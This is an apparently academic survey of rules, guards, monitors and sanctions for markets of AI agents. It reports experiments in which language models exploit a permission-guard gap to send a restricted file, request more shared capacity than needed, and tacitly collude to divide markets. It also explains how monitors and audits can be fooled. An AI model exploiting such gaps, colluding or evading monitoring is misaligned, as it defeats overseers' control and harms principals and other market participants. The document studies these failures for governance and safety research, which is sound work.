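*MASFIT* (Cuni, Esteva and colleagues, 2004) is the best evidence that governors can work in a real market. Cuni, Esteva and colleagues specified the institution in ISLANDER, ran it on AMELI and connected it to the auction houses of Tarragona and Vilanova. People in the hall kept bidding as before, and software agents bid against them for the same boxes. The price fell four times a second, too fast for messages from a distant computer, so each buyer agent sent its price limit to a staff agent that ran on the auction house's machines. In one round at Tarragona, three agents set limits of €12.50, €12 and €10. The staff agent for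 the buyer with the €12.50 limit stopped the price at €12.40, the first price within that limit.

Accounts differ on whether MASFIT went into commercial use. Cuni and colleagues wrote in 2004 that it was entering commercial exploitation, and *Regulating Virtual Interactions* calls it a production system. But Noriega's *Fencing the Open Fields* (2006) describes it as still in user tests, with the commercial launch waiting on a partner company's business model. MASFIT therefore shows that the design worked in real auction houses, but not that anyone built a lasting business on it.

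Compranet is a much larger success, but weaker evidence for this design. Mexico's comptroller's office designed a prototype in 1995, years before ISLANDER and AMELI existed, and a law then required federal agencies to buy through the system. Noriega treats it as an electronic institution because it imposes one protocol on every purchase, enforces deadlines and keeps bids secret until the award. It also lets suppliers appeal, and a successful appeal can force the agency to rerun the whole procurement, even after the software has accepted every step.

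Neither system was a hard test of blocking invalid actions. Compranet's users were government offices and their suppliers. MASFIT's buyers mostly chose their agents' strategies from a menu, with options such as bidding a fixed price or following the market. Agents with these strategies do not try to get around their governors, but a language-model agent might.

### Guards and prompts in the POLIS experiment

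In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) tested language models under different sets of rules, in 5,280 episodes across five studies. The work is the first from a research programme called POLIS. In the main study, a model plans a task for Alpha, an organisation that owns a restricted file. The model can give the task to a specialist inside Alpha or to a more attractive one at another organisation, Beta. The file may go to Beta only with approval or, in some scenarios, after authorised removal of its sensitive content.

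Sending the file to Beta is worth 10 points, or 9 with approval. The inside option is worth 10 points in the first version, then 8, 5 and 2, so obeying the rule by staying inside becomes less attractive with each version. Six professional settings, four payoff levels and four scenario types make 96 tasks. Four models each did every task under six regimes, which gives 384 episodes per regime.

| Regime | Episodes with a violation | Episodes completed without one |
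|---|---|---|
| No institution | 46 | 332 |
| Short prompt stating the rule | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed prompt | 0 | 365 |
| Detailed prompt plus the file's original permission | 7 | 359 |
| Guard that checks the current permission record | 22 | 358 |
| Guard that checks the original authority | 0 | 367 |

Both guards are programs that, like governors, allow or deny each action. The weaker guard failed because it relied on a permission record that ordinary work on the file could change, even though nobody with authority had granted permission. All 22 of its violations came from the 96 episodes designed to expose this gap. The stronger guard relied on the owner's original rule and accepted only approvals and authorised changes as exceptions.

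The weaker guard let an agent change what the platform treated as permitted, even though the agent lacked the institutional power to grant permission. A market would have the same flaw if a buyer agent could edit the buyer's credit limit. A governor therefore depends on control over who can change the state it consults, and any act that changes a permission needs its own check.

The models had no instruction to look for the gap, though they had information about which record the guard checked. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 of the 22 violations and Mistral Small 4 for the other four, while GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had none. Better models were not reliably safer. In a smaller test on the hardest cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 committed violations in a quarter of its episodes under the weaker guard, while the stronger guard again allowed none.

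An agent can still finish its task after a guard blocks one of its actions. The stronger guard blocked attempts in 51 episodes, after which the model kept control and could try something else. It finished the task safely in 44 of those episodes and never finished in the other seven. Under the weaker guard, 32 episodes contained a block, and eight of those later ended in a violation. Returning control to the agent after a block can let it complete the task, but also gives it another chance to get a violation past the guard.

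Like the stronger guard, the detailed prompt resulted in zero violations, but it did so because the models never attempted a forbidden action. This doesn't show that a market could rely on prompts alone. Zero violations in 384 episodes is compatible with a true rate of almost 1%, which would mean thousands of violations in a market with a million deals. Adding more information to the prompt also led to seven violations instead of none, and it isn't clear why. Most importantly, principals write the prompts in an open market, and some will tell their agents to ignore a rule when breaking it pays well, as with price collusion.

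X acknowledges a further weakness in the comparison between prompts and guards. The regimes differed both in what the models knew and in what the software blocked, so the results can't separate the two effects. The main experiment tested whether a guard can contain one model, and it provides little evidence about how agents in a market would deal with each other. A single planning model made all the decisions, and each task ended as soon as it reached a capable specialist, before the specialist acted.

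### Do the guarantees hold whatever agent takes part?

The stronger guard's record suggests an appealing claim, that a well-built institution can guarantee certain things whatever agent takes part. Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, tested a version of it in a simulated mining settlement. Its inhabitants draw water, dig ore and haul it. A ledger accepts or refuses each act by comparing it with the state of the simulated world, regardless of who attempts it or what they believe. The researchers fixed five properties in advance:

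- There is only one accepted history.
- The ledger refuses every invalid act and gives a machine-readable reason.
- An inhabitant can recover its duties from the record alone.
- The ledger never accepts the same piece of work twice.
- The ledger never accepts a false claim that a duty is complete.

They then interfered with the inhabitants' decision-making. In one experiment, they removed the filter that decides which observations become lasting beliefs. The number of stored beliefs rose from about 800 to 44,000, and accepted acts fell from about 17 per run to six. In others, they shut inhabitants down mid-task or replaced the original programs with a language model that kept no memory of its own. Finally, they told the inhabitants about a load of ore that did not exist. Those that trusted the source tried to act on this 5,455 times, and the ledger rejected every attempt. The five properties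 held in every run.

One of the five results is weaker than it looks. The language model claimed 2,581 times to have completed a duty, and every claim was true, so the check on false claims never had one to reject, as Marsden and colleagues point out. The other properties faced real tests. For example, the language model restarted after a shutdown with only the institution's record to work from, and the ledger accepted no work twice.

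The researchers built the ledger to refuse invalid acts and found that it did. They argue that this result is not circular, because engineers also have to test whether databases designed to stay consistent do so under load. That is fair, but the kind of load matters. The inhabitants in these experiments were confused, forgetful or misinformed, and none had a goal that rewarded getting round the ledger. The study also used one simulated world and one language model, with three runs for most conditions. It supports the claim that guarantees can survive when agents fail or are replaced, but it does not show that they survive a capable agent looking for a gap. POLIS found that some models will use a gap without encouragement.

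The guarantees also did not protect the agents themselves. Trusting inhabitants wasted about 900 actions per run on the imaginary ore, while inhabitants that distrusted the source wasted none. In a market where every attempt incurs a fee or uses computing time, a principal with a gullible agent could steadily lose money even if the platform's records were perfect.

Another part of the study kept the inhabitants the same and changed the institution. A tribunal had to decide who or what had caused collapses in the mine. Under one rule, each warning sign kept a record of the reading it replaced, so the tribunal could distinguish a sudden change from an old fault. The tribunal blamed an innocent party in 44 of 107 sabotage cases without this rule, and in four with it. The weaker guard in POLIS had a similar problem. In both cases the institution followed its procedure exactly but still went wrong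 because its records didn't show where a piece of information had come from, which better agents would not have fixed.

### What a platform cannot block

Noriega writes that an agent in this kind of institution cannot break a rule, because its governor "inhibits any misbehavior". This is true of the messages an agent sends through the governor, but a market also depends on much that happens outside those messages.

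Two agents may meet in a market and then settle privately to avoid its commission, just as a fisherman might sell straight from the boat. The llotja relies on contracts and other legal arrangements, not on the auctioneer, to get sellers to bring it their catch. In the computing deal, the seller can disconnect the machine at 12:05 because the machine is outside the platform. If the operator hosted the machines itself, the seller could no longer cut off the buyer, but the operator would become a cloud provider and every participant would depend on it much more.

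A governor can block an agent's messages but can't force it to send one. Obligations in these institutions have the form "if these messages have occurred, this agent must later send that one". For example, a buyer that wins a box must later pay in the settlement scene. If the buyer sends nothing, the governor has nothing to block. A time-out can move the scene to a state such as "unpaid", but it can't make the buyer pay. The rule that buyers can't leave with debts can't be enforced against an agent that disconnects and never comes back.

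The llotja largely avoids the problem by securing both sides of the trade in advance. The fish is already in the hall and the buyer has opened a line of credit, so the llotja can hand over the fish and charge the buyer without relying on either party to act. In an agent market, escrow can secure payments and data files in the same way, but not future computing hours.

Agents can also do harm through valid actions. The two bidders that collide at €24 could stall the auction on purpose, without losing anything themselves, while the rest of the fish loses its freshness. A designer who notices this can easily prevent it by having the scene count all the collisions in a round and block further bids from the same pair. In general, a platform can regiment a harmful pattern if the designer has foreseen it and the institution's state contains enough information to recognise it.

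Some harmful patterns involve no bad intentions. In another POLIS study, four separately acting models shared 100 units of computing capacity, and the software capped each request at 30. Some models that needed less than 30 requested exactly 30, which was valid under the cap. Showing the models the cap raised the number of such requests from 0 to 7 out of 256 when their goal was their own principal's payoff, and from 2 to 16 when it was the group's total welfare. The effect was small, and a short instruction to request only what the task needed reduced the number to zero in both cases.

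Without a cap, the goal of total welfare lowered GPT-4.1 Mini's efficiency from 99.7% to 82.5%, because some agents reasoned that the common good justified asking for more than their own tasks required. X found this after the planned analysis and treats it as a hypothesis to test. A platform could block the excess if it knew what each task needed, but in a real market the agents would have a reason to exaggerate those needs too.

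Collusion is even harder to block. Suppose the buyers in a fish auction agree that only one of them will bid for each box, and that this buyer will wait until the price is close to the reserve. The winning bid and the others' silence are both valid. A buyer may stay silent because of the agreement or because it already has enough fish, and the governor receives the same messages in both cases. To act against the group, the platform would have to infer an agreement from a long series of bids and silences, and it could be wrong.

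## Detecting violations with incomplete information

A platform has to detect the violations it cannot block, usually from an incomplete record. In the computing deal, a certified checking service can report when the buyer agent got access, but the report would be the same if the seller had supplied a slower chip than promised behind the same login.

### What a monitor can tell apart

Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout published a formal theory of norm monitors in 2013. In their theory, a monitor must give the same verdict on any two possible histories of a system that produce the same observations. If one history complies with a norm and the other violates it, any definite verdict will be wrong for one of them. More computing power does not help, because the observations don't contain the information needed to tell the histories apart.

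Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, define a monitor by the yes/no queries it can ask about each state. With k queries, it can distinguish at most 2<sup>k</sup> kinds of state. The monitor considers every history that fits the answers it has received:

- If all of them violate the norm, it reports a violation.
- If none of them do, it reports compliance.
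- If some do and some don't, it returns "undefined".

A monitor is perfect for a norm if it never returns "undefined". Suppose the monitor in the computing deal has only two queries, whether noon has come and whether the buyer has access, and the answers are always accurate.

| What happened | What the monitor records | Deadline norm | Chip norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named chip at 11:58 | access before noon | obeyed | obeyed |
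| Slower chip at 11:58 | access before noon | obeyed | violated |
| Named chip at 12:10 | access after noon | violated | obeyed |
| Slower chip at 12:10 | access after noon | violated | violated |

This monitor is perfect for the deadline norm. For the chip norm it always returns "undefined", because each record fits both a seller that kept its promise and one that didn't.

A monitor is sound if every violation it reports is real, and complete if it reports every real violation. The platform's monitoring can be both for the deadline, but for the chip, no rule based on these two queries can be. Accusing nobody is sound but misses any real violations, while accusing every seller is complete but can produce false reports.

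A monitor also needs some memory. Alechina, Dastani and Logan point out in *Norm Specification and Verification in Multi-Agent Systems* that the current state alone does not show whether an agent has violated a norm with a deadline. If the buyer has no access at 12:05, the seller may have missed the deadline, or may have met it at 11:58 and let the machine go offline later. The monitor only has to store one yes/no flag for each such norm, recording whether the duty is in force.

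The platform can make a monitor more sensitive by adding queries. For example, it could run a standard test job that the named chip can finish in ten minutes but most slower chips cannot. It can also infer some events that nobody observed. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) presents algorithms that reconstruct unobserved actions from observed ones, and reports that this significantly increased the number of violations detected. In a computing market, if a machine reserved for one buyer starts returning another buyer's results, the platform can infer that somebody reassigned it.

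### Replacing a norm that the monitor cannot check

When better observation is impossible or too expensive, the designer can change the norm instead. Alechina and colleagues use the example of a 60 mph speed limit and a camera that can only detect whether a car is going faster than 70. If cars travel at 60, 70 or 80, the camera cannot enforce the limit, but it can enforce a weaker norm against driving faster than 70. Everyone who breaks the weaker norm has also broken the original one, so enforcing it never punishes a driver who obeyed the limit, though drivers going 70 go unpunished.

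Alechina and colleagues give a general method for finding the weaker norm. For an obligation, the new norm counts a violation only if the observations guarantee that the duty had started and the deadline has come without the agent doing what it had to do. For a prohibition, the observations must guarantee that the agent did the forbidden thing while the ban was in force. They prove that no other checkable norm detects more violations without punishing some agents unfairly. Finding the weaker norm can take exponential time, and they show that a much faster general method is unlikely to exist. This shouldn't matter for a contract as short as the computing deal.

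With the test job, the seller's duty changes from providing the named chip to providing any machine that finishes the job within ten minutes. A buyer that only needs speed loses nothing, but one whose model needs the named chip's larger memory may be unable to run its program, and it has no claim against the seller.

A designer could also err on the strict side. A limit of eight minutes would catch more substitutes, but it would wrongly forbid some named chips that take nine. Alechina and colleagues err on the lenient side because violations carry penalties. Strictness makes more sense when a missed violation would be very harmful and the response to a flag is mild, such as a short pause while somebody checks.

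Even the lenient norm can be unfair if the designer is wrong about how the observations relate to the facts. In this example, the designer assumed that the named chip always finishes within ten minutes. If an overheated chip takes twelve, the platform will punish a seller that supplied what it promised.

Alechina and colleagues want agents to know which norms are actually in force, so that they can decide rationally whether to comply. But if the ten-minute limit is published, a dishonest seller also learns which cheap chips it can safely supply. Keeping the limit secret would make cheating harder, but honest sellers would not know what standard to meet.

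### When about half the accusations are false

Real tests make random errors too. A congested network can slow down the right chip, and a substandard machine may pass by luck. Even a fairly accurate test can produce a surprising number of false accusations.

Suppose that 5% of 1,000 deliveries are substandard, and that the monitor catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It correctly flags 45 of the 50 substandard deliveries. It also flags 5% of the 950 good ones, which is 47.5. The probability that a flagged delivery is really substandard is therefore:

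(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.49

So slightly more than half the accusations are false, because the base rate (the share of all deliveries that are substandard) is low. There are 19 good deliveries for every bad one, so a small error rate on the good ones produces about as many flags as a high detection rate on the bad ones. The next table varies the numbers one at a time.

| Substandard deliveries | Caught | Good deliveries wrongly flagged | Correct accusations per 1,000 | False accusations per 1,000 | Share of accusations correct |
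|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 5% | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 5% | 100% | 5% | 50 | 47.5 | 51% |
| 5% | 90% | 1% | 45 | 9.5 | 83% |
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |

Catching every substandard delivery barely reduces the share of accusations that are false, while cutting the false alarm rate to 1% reduces it a lot. The last row is more awkward for a market operator because it shows that this share rises when sellers become more honest, even though the monitor is as accurate as before.

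One remedy is to test flagged deliveries again. If the second test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, about 40 correct accusations and two false ones remain, so 94% are correct. However, nearly ten substandard deliveries now go undetected instead of five. Independence is also a strong assumption, since an overheated machine may well fail both tests.

Another remedy is to judge sellers by the share of all their deliveries that the monitor flags, because a single flag is weak evidence. An honest seller that makes 100 deliveries should expect about five flags, while one that always supplied substandard machines would get about 90, so the two are easy to tell apart. A platform that instead suspended sellers after three flags would have an 88% chance of suspending the honest seller.

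### Audits

At $500 for 100 hours, a 15-minute test uses $1.25 of computing time, which is affordable for a deal of this size. But a typical x402 payment is only a few cents, so almost any separate test would cost more than the purchase. In *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments*, Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi study a general version of this problem, in which a designer with a limited budget chooses among monitors that each have a cost and can observe only part of the system.

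A cheaper option is to test a random sample. If the platform audits one delivery in ten with a test that catches 90% of substandard machines, a seller that cheats once has a 9% chance of being caught. That chance rises to about 85% if it cheats 20 times and 99% if it cheats 50 times. Random audits therefore work well against sellers that stay in the market and cheat often, but poorly against a seller that cheats once on a large order and leaves.

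It would be better to run a quick check on every delivery and save the careful test for those it flags than to audit deliveries at random. Random audits don't solve the base-rate problem, because the audited deliveries contain the same proportion of bad ones as the rest, whereas about half of the flagged deliveries are substandard in the example above. The platform should still audit some unflagged deliveries, since this is the only way to learn what the quick check misses, but it would have to test about 180 of them to expect to find one bad delivery.

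A seller that can recognise an audit will run the test job on the named chip and everything else on the slow one, so an auditor should look like an ordinary customer. A language model can play that part. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, trained a small model to pose as a customer of a flight-booking agent and look for breaches of the agent's 20 policies, such as one requiring confirmation before a booking. The model could read only the agent's replies, not its instructions or tool use. When the results were scored by fixed rules, the trained auditors exposed breaches of up to 55% of the policies, compared with 5% for a set of scripted conversations.

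During training, though, software scored each conversation using the full record, including tool calls that a customer never sees. A market operator doesn't have such records for other people's agents. It could train an auditor on its own agents and hope that the skill carries over to theirs.

### Logs that platforms cannot share

A complete log of a market would make monitoring much easier, but it would also reveal what each principal buys, how much it pays and perhaps what it is building. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), which used a collusion detector in a simulated market, notes that privacy and legal constraints limit central logging across organisations. These organisations may also lack a party they all trust to keep the log.

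Testerink, Bulling and Dastani analyse networks of local monitors that share only yes/no results in *Security and Robustness Issues in Collaborative Runtime Verification*. In their example, a roadside sign warns drivers about traffic jams, and a monitor at the sign must determine whether a car that passed it got stuck anyway. A monitor on each of the two possible routes checks for this. A fourth monitor combines their answers and reports only whether the car avoided jams on both routes, so the monitor at the sign does not receive the car's route. In a computing market, a monitor at the data centre could report that a machine stayed available for the full 100 hours without revealing what the buyer ran on it.

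Such a network can still leak information, because an attacker that queries a route monitor directly and learns that the car got stuck there also learns which road it was on. The network can also lose its ability to detect violations when a single part fails. Without the fourth monitor, the one at the sign can detect that the car passed but not what happened to it afterwards. Testerink and colleagues' method identifies these critical parts at the design stage, so the designer can protect or duplicate them. Their model assumes that information travels without delay. This may not be a serious limitation, because Bauer and Falcone found that their network of local monitors detected violations with negligible delay. It also generally needed fewer messages than sending everything to a central point.

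A bigger drawback of sharing only yes/no answers is that somebody has to choose the questions beforehand. If a platform discovers a new kind of fraud in June, the answers it collected in May will probably be useless for detecting it. Each local monitor could keep its detailed log for a fixed period and release parts of it to an investigator who has good reason to ask, though the log could leak in the meantime.

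### Violations spread across agents and platforms

Some violations cannot be detected by any single local monitor. Suppose a rule limits each buyer to 1,000 hours a month on a certain chip, and a buyer gets 600 hours on each of two platforms. Each platform's records show the buyer under the limit, so the platforms would not discover the violation by telling each other only whether the buyer complied. They could discover it by sharing the buyer's total hours, but each would then learn how much its customer buys from a competitor.

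As a compromise, each platform can report whether the buyer has bought more than 500 hours. Two positive answers prove a violation without revealing the totals. This is another norm approximation. It never accuses an innocent buyer, but it misses a violator that buys 900 hours on one platform and 200 on the other. It works only if the platforms know that both accounts belong to the same buyer.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite research showing that individually harmless disclosures can also combine to reveal something that a policy protects. For example, one agent might tell a trader that a data centre has only one large customer this month, and another might mention that a drug company rents machines there. Neither has revealed how much computing power the company is using, but the trader can now work it out. To catch this, a monitor needs a history of what several agents disclosed and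 to whom, which is itself sensitive. Agents may also coordinate in ways that a monitor does not detect.

### Language models as compliance judges

Terms such as "reasonable efforts" cannot be reduced to yes/no queries, but a platform could ask a language model for a verdict on them. In 2026 several research groups measured how often such verdicts are right.

In PROBE's flight-booking test, ordinary code could check 16 of the 20 policies from the record. The other four required a judgment about meaning, such as whether the customer had explicitly confirmed a booking, and a language model helped make that judgment. People reviewed 207 instances and found 42 violations. The model had flagged 38 of these, but it had also flagged 121 of the 165 instances without a violation. Its catch rate of 90% matches that of the monitor in the delivery example, but its false-alarm rate was 73% instead of 5%.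 At these rates, it would flag about 45 of the 1,000 deliveries correctly and almost 700 falsely.

The judge may do better in an ordinary market. The auditor's training reward included the judge's verdicts, and Mishra and colleagues observed that training against such a judge leads to over-optimisation, in which a model learns to score well with the judge instead of finding real violations. After the human review, they rescored all the methods with fixed rules.

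In *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested language models as judges on 318 simulated customer-service conversations. They secretly replaced some of the agent's guidelines with incompatible ones, so they knew which turns broke the real guidelines. OpenAI's GPT-5 caught between 78% and 84% of the violating turns, depending on the industry, while the older GPT-4o caught between 51% and 57%. On compliant turns, GPT-5 named the right guideline and found no violation about 92% of the time, so it wrongly reported a violation in at most about 8% of them.

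At those error rates, mistakes accumulate over a long conversation. GPT-5 judged every turn correctly in only 28% to 47% of conversations, which averaged about 17 turns. This measure is strict because naming the wrong guideline even once counts as failure. The violations were also unusually hard to detect, because Yang and colleagues had searched for ones that a judge missed. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and its successors would probably score higher. A small model the researchers trained for the task already outperformed the leading general models.

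Newer models still make mistakes. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) compared human reviewers with a committee of three recent models, Fable 5, GPT 5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, on 30 runs from a benchmark called ClawsBench. The reviewers found five violations, and the committee found one of them. The committee agreed with the reviewers on 24 of the 30 runs, one fewer than if it had never flagged anything. Five violations are too few for a precise estimate, and the two human reviewers initially disagreed on three runs. But this committee missed most violations, whereas the judge in PROBE flagged far too many cases, so a platform can't assume that every model judge errs in the same direction. It would have to test its own judge on cases that people have already decided, and repeat the test whenever it changed the model or the rules.

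A platform can rely less on these judges by using code to check any term where the record is enough to show whether it was violated. When a model finds a violation of one of the remaining terms, the platform could refer the case to a person or run a more careful test. That would limit the harm from false accusations, but it would not catch the violations that the model misses.

A better model still cannot detect violations that depend on facts it does not have. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies actions that look acceptable but break a policy because of something outside the agent's view, such as an attribute of a customer or an earlier event. A judge with the same limited view cannot distinguish a violation from a permitted action, just as the monitor cannot tell which chip the seller supplied. Wu and Gong's checker, which has access to the relevant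 facts, reached 93% accuracy under favorable conditions. Establishing the right answers took human review, which changed 32 of the 600 original labels. To use such a checker, a market would have to give it customer records and trading histories, which many principals would rather keep private.

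## Fines and suspension as deterrents

Once a monitor reports a violation, the platform has to respond. If the seller in the computing deal supplied a slower chip than it promised, the platform could fine the seller, make it compensate the buyer, suspend it or make the violation public. The choice also affects honest sellers, because monitors make mistakes and sellers may avoid a market where one accident could ruin them.

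### Types of sanction

Material sanctions take away money or access, while reputational ones make other agents less willing to deal with the violator. Automatic sanctions follow from the rules and the monitor's report, while discretionary ones require someone to decide. A sanction can be punitive, meant to make violations unattractive, or restorative, meant to repair the damage or return the violator to good standing.

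| Response to the slower chip | Effect | Decision | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 to the buyer from the seller's deposit | material | automatic | restorative |
| $300 fine, paid to the platform | material | automatic | punitive |
| Suspension by an arbitrator | material | discretionary | punitive |
| Entry in the seller's public record | reputational | automatic | punitive |
| Public apology, on an arbitrator's order | reputational | discretionary | restorative |

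Lopes Cardoso distinguishes deterrence from "retribution", which he uses to mean compensating the victim rather than the usual sense of punishment. In ANTE, the contract sets the compensation, and the institution can add a fine as a deterrent.

Human regulators often combine sanctions. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, describe two Sydney waste companies, Bingo Industries and Aussie Skips, that agreed to raise their prices. A court fined Bingo AU$30 million and Aussie Skips AU$3.5 million. It also fined their former chief executives and banned them from managing corporations for five years.

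Discretion lets an arbitrator excuse a seller whose power failed, but it depends on the arbitrator's judgment, and other agents in the market may be poor arbitrators. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) simulated a game in which players choose how much to pay into a shared fund that benefits everyone. When players could pay to punish each other, humans' final contributions were about 12 tokens higher, while those of language-model agents were between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens lower. The agents tended to punish the more generous players, which removed the incentive to contribute.

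### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty deters an agent that cares only about money if

p × S ≥ g

where p is the probability that the agent incurs the penalty, S is its size and g is the gain from the violation. Suppose the slower chip saves the seller $60 and the platform catches one substitution in five. The penalty must then reach $60 / 0.2 = $300. At exactly $300 the seller is indifferent, so the platform should charge slightly more. If it caught every second substitution, $120 would be enough.

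S includes everything the seller loses when the platform catches it. The $300 could be $50 in compensation and a $250 fine, or a smaller fine and a suspension that costs the seller the rest in lost sales. Similarly, g has to include everything the seller gains before the platform penalizes it. A seller that makes ten substitutions before then has saved $600.

False alarms raise the necessary penalty. If the monitor also flags 5% of good deliveries, cheating raises the chance of a penalty only from 5% to 20%. The penalty must therefore be $60 / 0.15 = $400, and an honest seller loses an average of $20 per delivery, or 4% of the price.

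For very small purchases, the necessary penalty can be far larger than the price. If a seller saves two cents by sending stale data and the platform checks one sale in 1,000, the penalty must be at least $20. The platform can't collect it if the seller abandons its identity. A deposit solves this problem but ties up money. With a $300 deposit for each contract, a seller with 20 open contracts would have $6,000 locked up to secure $10,000 of sales.

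A flat fine also gives a violator no reason to limit the damage. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) draws on the economist Joseph Harrington's model of a cartel that risks detection. In that model, flat fines alone do not change the price the cartel eventually settles on. Damages that grow with the overcharge lower that price, because each further price rise adds to the expected penalty.

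A fine that is too small can be worse than none. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) cites a study by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini in which daycare centres began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, because they treated the fine as a price for permission.

The condition gives the smallest penalty that prevents a violation, but preventing it may not be the best outcome. Lopes Cardoso reports the standard result from the economics of law that a penalty equal to the harm gives risk-neutral agents the right incentives if the authorities catch every violation. Such agents break a rule only if they gain more than the victim loses. If agents dislike risk, the best penalty tends to be lower, because the risk already discourages them.

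### ANTE's adaptive fines

A platform rarely knows how much its agents gain from a violation or how much risk they will accept. In *Adaptive Deterrence Sanctions in a Normative Framework*, Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira proposed a method that doesn't need this information. Each obligation carries a fine that starts at zero. After each round, the method raises the fine by 0.1 if too many agents violated the obligation, and otherwise lowers it by 0.01. The fine therefore keeps falling until violations become common again.

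"Too many" means roughly 10% of all agents if everyone faces the obligation. The rule is more lenient when fewer do. If 1,000 of 10,000 agents face an obligation, the rule allows about 245 violations, equal to nearly a quarter of the agents obliged.

Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira tested the method on 10,000 simulated agents over 1,000 rounds. Performing an obligation cost an agent 10 and gave its partner 12. Each agent had a "risk tolerance" and a "social awareness", both between 0 and 1:

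- An agent with risk tolerance r signed a contract only if the highest fine it could face was at most 10r / (1 − r).
- An agent with social awareness s performed an obligation unless it expected to gain more than 10s / (1 − s) by violating it.

In every reported combination of contracts and strategies, the fines rose and then settled. In one contract, each side owed the other something, and a side that failed owed a remedy that cost just as much. Some agents planned the whole contract ahead and expected their partners to do the same. At first, these agents violated even the first obligation because they expected nothing in return. Once the fines for withholding the remedies were high enough, the fines on the original obligations fell to zero, and by round 400 nobody was violating those obligations.

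An agent saves nothing by failing to perform if it is certain to pay a remedy that costs as much as performing. A market could therefore concentrate on making sellers pay compensation, as long as the compensation is at least that large.

Heavier fines also reduced the number of contracts. If agents' risk tolerances are spread evenly, then under the signing rule a fine of 2.5 deters a fifth of them from signing, and a fine of 10 deters half. The effect was marginal with most strategies but larger among agents that planned ahead, because stopping them from cheating took higher fines.

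The method failed when most agents were both selfish and afraid of risk. An agent with both values at 0.1 signs only if no fine exceeds about 1.1. But if violating an obligation saves it 10, it performs only if the fine is at least about 8.9, so no fine can make it both sign and perform. In the simulation, few such agents signed contracts, and those that did tended to violate them. Lopes Cardoso considers this mix of agents unlikely.

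The simulation shows that the updating rule can find workable fines, but it is weak evidence of how many real agents would leave a market. The model's signing rule makes agents avoid contracts with high fines, even if they intend to perform and no monitor ever accuses them wrongly. In a real market, an agent with reliable machines might accept a high fine, while one that faces frequent false alarms would have good reason to refuse.

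The model also assumes that the platform detects every violation at no cost. If the platform caught only one in five, a market where 40% of agents cheated would appear to have a violation rate of 8%, and the method would lower the fine. An operator would need to estimate the detection rate, perhaps from careful audits, and correct for it.

### The governance graph

ANTE's simulated agents followed simple formulas, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested fines on language models, using a framework they call Institutional AI. In a companion paper, *Institutional AI: A Governance Framework for Distributional AGI Safety*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that aligning each model separately is not enough, because models may pursue unintended goals, override written rules when doing so benefits them, or drift into collusion even if each is harmless alone. They propose changing the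 agents' environment instead, so that following the rules becomes each agent's most profitable choice.

The main tool is a governance graph, which is a published, machine-readable list of the statuses an agent can have and the permitted moves between them. The rules follow Crawford and Ostrom's grammar of institutions, and each rule's "or else" field specifies a move in the graph. A program called the Oracle checks public market data for signs of collusion, using fixed thresholds and no language model. A second program, the Controller, applies the sanctions. It can make only the moves in the graph, and it logs each one.

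| Status | Consequence | Way back to active |
|---|---|---|
| Active | none | already there |
| Warning | public notice, no cost | the warning expires |
| Fined | 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200 | a clean record, or a credit |
| Credited | short period of rehabilitation | the period ends |
| Suspended | no production for a fixed time, such as five rounds | the suspension expires |

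A firm that made a profit of $1,600 in a round would pay a fine of $560 at the lowest rate and the full $1,600 at the highest. After two consecutive rounds in which the market looks healthier, it earns a credit that it can use to reduce its fine by one level. It can hold up to three credits, which expire over time. Firms get no relief while one firm still dominates a product.

Sanctioned firms should have a way to recover, because a firm that has already lost everything has no further reason to comply. But this can also let firms cheat and recover repeatedly, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list cost-free cycles among the loopholes that future tests should look for.

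### The collusion experiment

In the January 2026 experiment, two firms made two products, A and B. Each round, a language model decided how much of each product its firm would make, up to 100 units in total. Prices fell as the firms' combined output rose. Economists call this Cournot competition. The models were told to maximise long-run profit. They could see recent quantities, prices and profits and keep notes, but they could not send each other messages.

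The danger is that the firms divide the market. If one makes only product A and the other only product B, each has a monopoly and can charge more. In a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, which the new experiment partly replicates, language models did this without being told to collude.

The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model competed against a copy of itself and against each of the other two, which makes six configurations. With 15 runs per configuration, there were 90 runs in each of three conditions:

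- **Ungoverned:** the firms had no rules against collusion.
- **Written prohibition:** a fixed notice in each prompt banned coordinating, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that someone might be monitoring the firms' decisions.
- **Institution:** the Oracle and Controller applied the governance graph, and each firm received an update on its status every round.

The researchers measured collusion with two statistics, concentration and specialisation. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a product. It is 0.5 if the two firms sell equal amounts and 1 if one firm sells everything. Specialisation is the spread of a firm's two quantities divided by their average. It is 0 if the firm makes equal amounts of both products and 1 if it makes only one.

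Firms with different costs would specialise somewhat even if they competed honestly, so the researchers compared both statistics with the Nash equilibrium, in which neither firm can earn more by changing only its own quantities. They graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). A run counted as severe if, for example, a firm's specialisation was more than 2.5 times the equilibrium level.

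| Result | Ungoverned | Written prohibition | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
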